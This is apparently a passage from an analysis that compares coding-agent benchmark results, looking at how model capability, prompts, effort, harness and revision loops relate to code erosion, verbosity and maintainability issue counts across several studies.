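Higher capability is more strongly linked to lower verbosity than to lower erosion. Across the best run from each of the 22 models, excluding runs with a known quality prompt, the isolated solve rate has a correlation of −0.65 with verbosity and −0.42 with erosion. Much of the link with erosion comes from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Among the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested with one prompt, the correlation with erosion is −0.47, but it is close to zero without those two.

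The two measures can diverge widely, as they do for GPT-6.1 Sol. Its individual lines are concise, with a verbosity of 0.22, close to the average of 0.19 for human repositories, and only 1.3% of them are copies. But its erosion is 0.70, about twice the human average of 0.34, which means that most of the program's complexity is still in a few large functions.

### Prompt, effort and harness

Some differences on the leaderboard come from the prompt rather than the model. GPT-5.4 appears three times without explanation, but the costs and solve rates in its rows match those for the three prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried: standard (erosion 0.51), plan-first (0.39) and anti-slop (0.28). GPT-5.3-Codex also has three rows for the same reason.

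GPT-5.4 ranks first when the leaderboard is sorted by erosion because of its prompt. MiniMax M2.7 has two rows with the same harness, version and effort, but erosion of 0.73 in one and 0.51 in the other. The 0.73 run matches the standard prompt in the paper, and a different prompt is the most likely explanation for the 0.51 run. The rows for the newest models don't name a prompt either, so comparisons with GPT-5.5 assume that those models used the standard one.

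Effort also matters. Three models appear at both medium and extra-high effort:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Isolated solve rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 29.6% → 27.6% | $0.99 → $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.16 | 29.1% → 31.6% | $1.33 → $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 25.5% → 28.1% | $1.25 → $2.64 |

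Erosion and verbosity fell in all three pairs, while the number of checkpoints solved rose or fell by only four or five. The Opus 5.5 pair is better evidence of a large effect than the Astra pair, because both Opus runs used the same version of Claude Code, while the Astra runs used different versions of Codex. In each pair, the run with cleaner code cost two to four times as much as the other.

In this one run, GPT-6 Sol's verbosity improved only slightly with more effort because two large changes mostly offset each other. The share of copied lines rose from 2.5% to 20.3%, while the share of lines flagged as wasteful but not copied, found by subtracting the copied share from verbosity, fell from about 37% to 16%.

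The harness has little effect on erosion, even when it changes how many tests an agent passes. Kimi K2.5 had an erosion score of 0.72 in its own harness and 0.71 in both OpenCode and Claude Code. Moving GLM 5.1 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised the share of checkpoints passing the core tests from 20% to 40%, but erosion stayed at about 0.70.

### Kadam's thirteen models

Kadam measured capability with the new contest problems used in the experiments on quality techniques. To measure maintainability, Kadam used code that each model wrote in a single call for two other benchmarks, RACE and NoFunEval. The NoFunEval tasks are edits meant to improve a property such as maintainability. SonarQube and the Opus 5.5 judge scored the code from both benchmarks.

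Kadam also ran the models as agents on several longer benchmarks, including SlopCodeBench. The table gives the results for eight of the thirteen:

| Model | Contest problems solved | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating | Erosion on SlopCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 21.4 | 4.30 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.4% | 21.1 | 4.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.8% | 22.6 | 4.19 | 0.36 |
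| GLM-5.3 | 57.5% | 23.5 | 4.09 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 51.9% | 24.2 | 4.07 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 41.1% | 26.1 | 3.88 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.7% | 26.5 | 3.74 | 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.9% | 29.2 | 3.55 | 0.57 |

Across all thirteen models, the contest score has a correlation of −0.96 with the density of issues and 0.90 with the judge's rating. Its correlation with how efficiently the code runs is only 0.22, so the stronger models aren't better on every measure.

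Among the ten stronger models alone, the correlation between contest score and issue density is still −0.93, so the high correlation across all thirteen doesn't come only from the gap between those ten and the three much weaker models.

The judge, Opus 5.5, also rated its own code and may have scored it too highly. Kadam had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the same programs, and the two judges ranked the thirteen models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Both gave Opus 5.5 the same rank.

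The differences are moderate. Opus 5.5 has 27% fewer issues per 1,000 lines than gpt-oss-120b. Its programs are also shorter, averaging 31 lines against 45, so each has about half as many issues (0.67 against 1.31). Selecting the best of four programs lowers gpt-oss-120b's rate to 21.8 issues per 1,000 lines, nearly the same as Opus 5.5's rate without selection. But the selection rule favours programs with few findings, and the selected code still has higher cognitive complexity than Opus 5.5's (10.4 against 7.7) and a lower rating (3.92 against 4.30).

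### Asking for quality

Kadam concludes that stronger models write cleaner code "by default", but the tasks behind that conclusion, from RACE and NoFunEval, didn't test default behaviour. Their prompts name a quality requirement, such as a limit on function length or a request for maintainable code. A model that follows instructions better will score higher on such tasks even if it writes no cleaner code when nobody asks. Kadam makes the same criticism of quality benchmarks elsewhere in the review. SlopCodeBench's standard prompt doesn't include a quality requirement.

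This difference explains much of the conflict if stronger models respond more to quality instructions. The experiments by Orlanski and colleagues provide a little evidence that they do. The anti-slop prompt reduced erosion by 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5. But three models from one company are too few to establish a general rule, and the reductions in verbosity (33%, 28% and 36%) don't follow the same pattern.

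### Counting only correct programs

Kadam's maintainability scores include failing programs, which more capable models write less often. This could make the code of more capable models look cleaner, because failing programs scored worse on average in *Beyond Functional Correctness*. Some failing programs, however, are short enough to score well.

SonarSource avoided the problem by examining only programs that passed. Kadam reports that the company's paper found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing Java solutions. In a related analysis by the company, Claude Sonnet 4 had a 6.3% higher pass rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its bugs were 93% more severe. SonarSource sells code analysis, so it benefits if test scores are a poor guide to quality. The models are also old. Kadam and SonarSource both used SonarQube to count issues, so the choice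 of tool probably doesn't explain the difference between their results.

Kadam's own data on FrontierCode point the same way. For each model, Kadam gives the share of tasks it solved correctly and its overall score, which also deducts points for weaknesses in quality. Dividing the deduction by the share of correct tasks shows how much a typical correct solution loses:

| Model | Correct | Overall score | Lost per correct solution |
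|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2% | 53.1% | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 56.5% | 49.1% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.5% | 46.9% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.6% | 44.6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 21.2% | 18.5% | 13% |
| MiniMax M3 | 15.8% | 14.6% | 8% |

The loss is between 8% and 15% for all thirteen models and is almost unrelated to how many tasks a model solves (correlation 0.16). More capable models do get higher overall FrontierCode scores, but almost entirely because they solve more tasks. The weakest models solve so few tasks that their individual figures are unreliable, and they may solve mainly the easier ones, where clean code is also easier to write.

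The same model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. METR's maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, but in CodeThread, GPT-5 was the only one of four models that did no worse when it built on its own code.

### Task length, metrics and ceilings

Short tasks may not reveal the structural problems that appear in longer ones. The programs behind Kadam's issue counts average 31 to 45 lines, which leaves few decisions about how to divide up the work. A linter can find a missing docstring in a program of any size, but a function with 69 independent paths needs a longer program. Kadam also cites a study that compared Java code from four early models with professional solutions. The models' code had more code smells, and the gap widened as the tasks became more complex.

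The choice of metric probably also contributes. Issue density and verbosity depend mostly on individual lines, and both improve as models become more capable. Erosion depends on how complexity is spread across functions, and it improves much less reliably on the leaderboard. A model can learn to drop redundant variables and needless comments without learning when to split a function.

Neither explanation fits Kadam's SlopCodeBench results, which come from long tasks and use the same erosion measure as the leaderboard. They have a correlation of −0.97 with the share of tasks solved on DeepSWE, or −0.90 among the ten stronger models. The two sets of scores disagree even about the same models:

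| Model | Kadam | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.70 at medium effort, 0.50 at extra-high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.36 | 0.70 at medium effort |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.38 | 0.56 at extra-high effort |

Kadam gives no reason for the difference. The harness is an unlikely cause, since it changed erosion so little for Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Effort doesn't seem enough to explain the difference either, since Opus 5.5's erosion on the leaderboard, even at extra-high effort, is much higher than in Kadam's results.

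A prompt that asks for clean code could account for most of the gap between Kadam's scores and the leaderboard's. Kadam's ten stronger models score between 0.33 and 0.46, and the only leaderboard runs below 0.46 are three that used the anti-slop or plan-first prompt. If Kadam's agents also had such a prompt, their results would again show that stronger models follow quality instructions better. This is a guess based on the size of the scores, and a difference in scoring could also explain the gap. Rerunning Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with a published prompt, effort setting and scoring version would settle the question.

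The best models still have room to improve, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain the conflict. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 with a better prompt, and GPT-6 Sol, whose erosion is 0.75 or more, has even more room. On Kadam's short tasks, Opus 5.5 has 21.4 issues per 1,000 lines after one call but 7.8 with the analyser loop, and its rating rises from 4.30 to 4.73 with best-of-four selection. Ceilings do affect correctness, and therefore which models benefit from another round of revision.

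### Who gains from a loop

In early work by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 benefited from self-repair but GPT-3.5 often didn't. In Kadam's experiments, the weaker model gained more. The table shows how results for Claude Opus 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b changed when each was allowed up to four calls instead of one. HumanEval+ changes are in percentage points, and rating changes are on the judge's five-point scale.

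| Method | HumanEval+: Opus 5.5 | HumanEval+: gpt-oss | Rating: Opus 5.5 | Rating: gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser loop | −6.2 | +3.6 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Self-critique | −6.9 | +0.3 | +0.01 | +0.43 |
| Separate reviewer | −0.6 | +8.1 | +0.17 | +0.56 |

With self-critique, the model comments on its own draft and revises it. With a separate reviewer, the same model checks the draft against a list of criteria in a fresh conversation. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference in correctness came from the fresh conversation, since self-critique left its score practically unchanged.

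These findings are compatible with the early work, partly because the models described as "weak" are now more capable. gpt-oss-120b solves 81% of HumanEval+ in one call and is weak only compared with the other models in the experiment. In Arimbur's newer experiment, repair also produced gains for all seven models, including one with only 8 billion parameters.

The kind of feedback also matters, because a linter finding, unlike a failed test, identifies the line and the rule, so even a modest model can often act on it. In Kadam's experiments, the analyser loop cut maintainability issues per 1,000 lines by 61% to 64% for each of the four main models. The weaker models started with more issues, so a similar percentage cut removed more of them.

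For correctness, the repair rate α and damage rate β from Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment show why the middle of the range can gain most. If a model's first draft is correct with probability p, one round of revision changes the share of correct programs by

(1 − p)α − pβ.

Here are three invented cases:

| Model | p | α | β | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −1.6 points |
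| Middling | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03 | +5.6 points |
| Strong | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.8 points |

The weak model has many programs to repair but rarely succeeds. The strong model is good at repair but has few broken programs left, so even though it only occasionally breaks one of the other 96%, it breaks more programs than it repairs. Revision helps only while p is below α/(α + β), which is about 0.91 for the strong model. If a complete test suite stops the loop once a program passes, β is zero and revision can't make even a very strong model's results worse, but Kadam's analyser loop has only a few example tests.

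In Kadam's DeepSWE results, nine of the ten stronger models solved fewer tasks with analyser feedback between runs than in a single run, with an average loss of 3.2 points across the ten. Most of the individual losses are within the margin of error, but nine out of ten models getting worse is unlikely to be chance. The losses are surprising because a strong model has more left to repair on harder tasks, which should make a loop more useful. With a separate reviewer, the same ten models gained an average of 1.0 point, with six improving and four getting worse.
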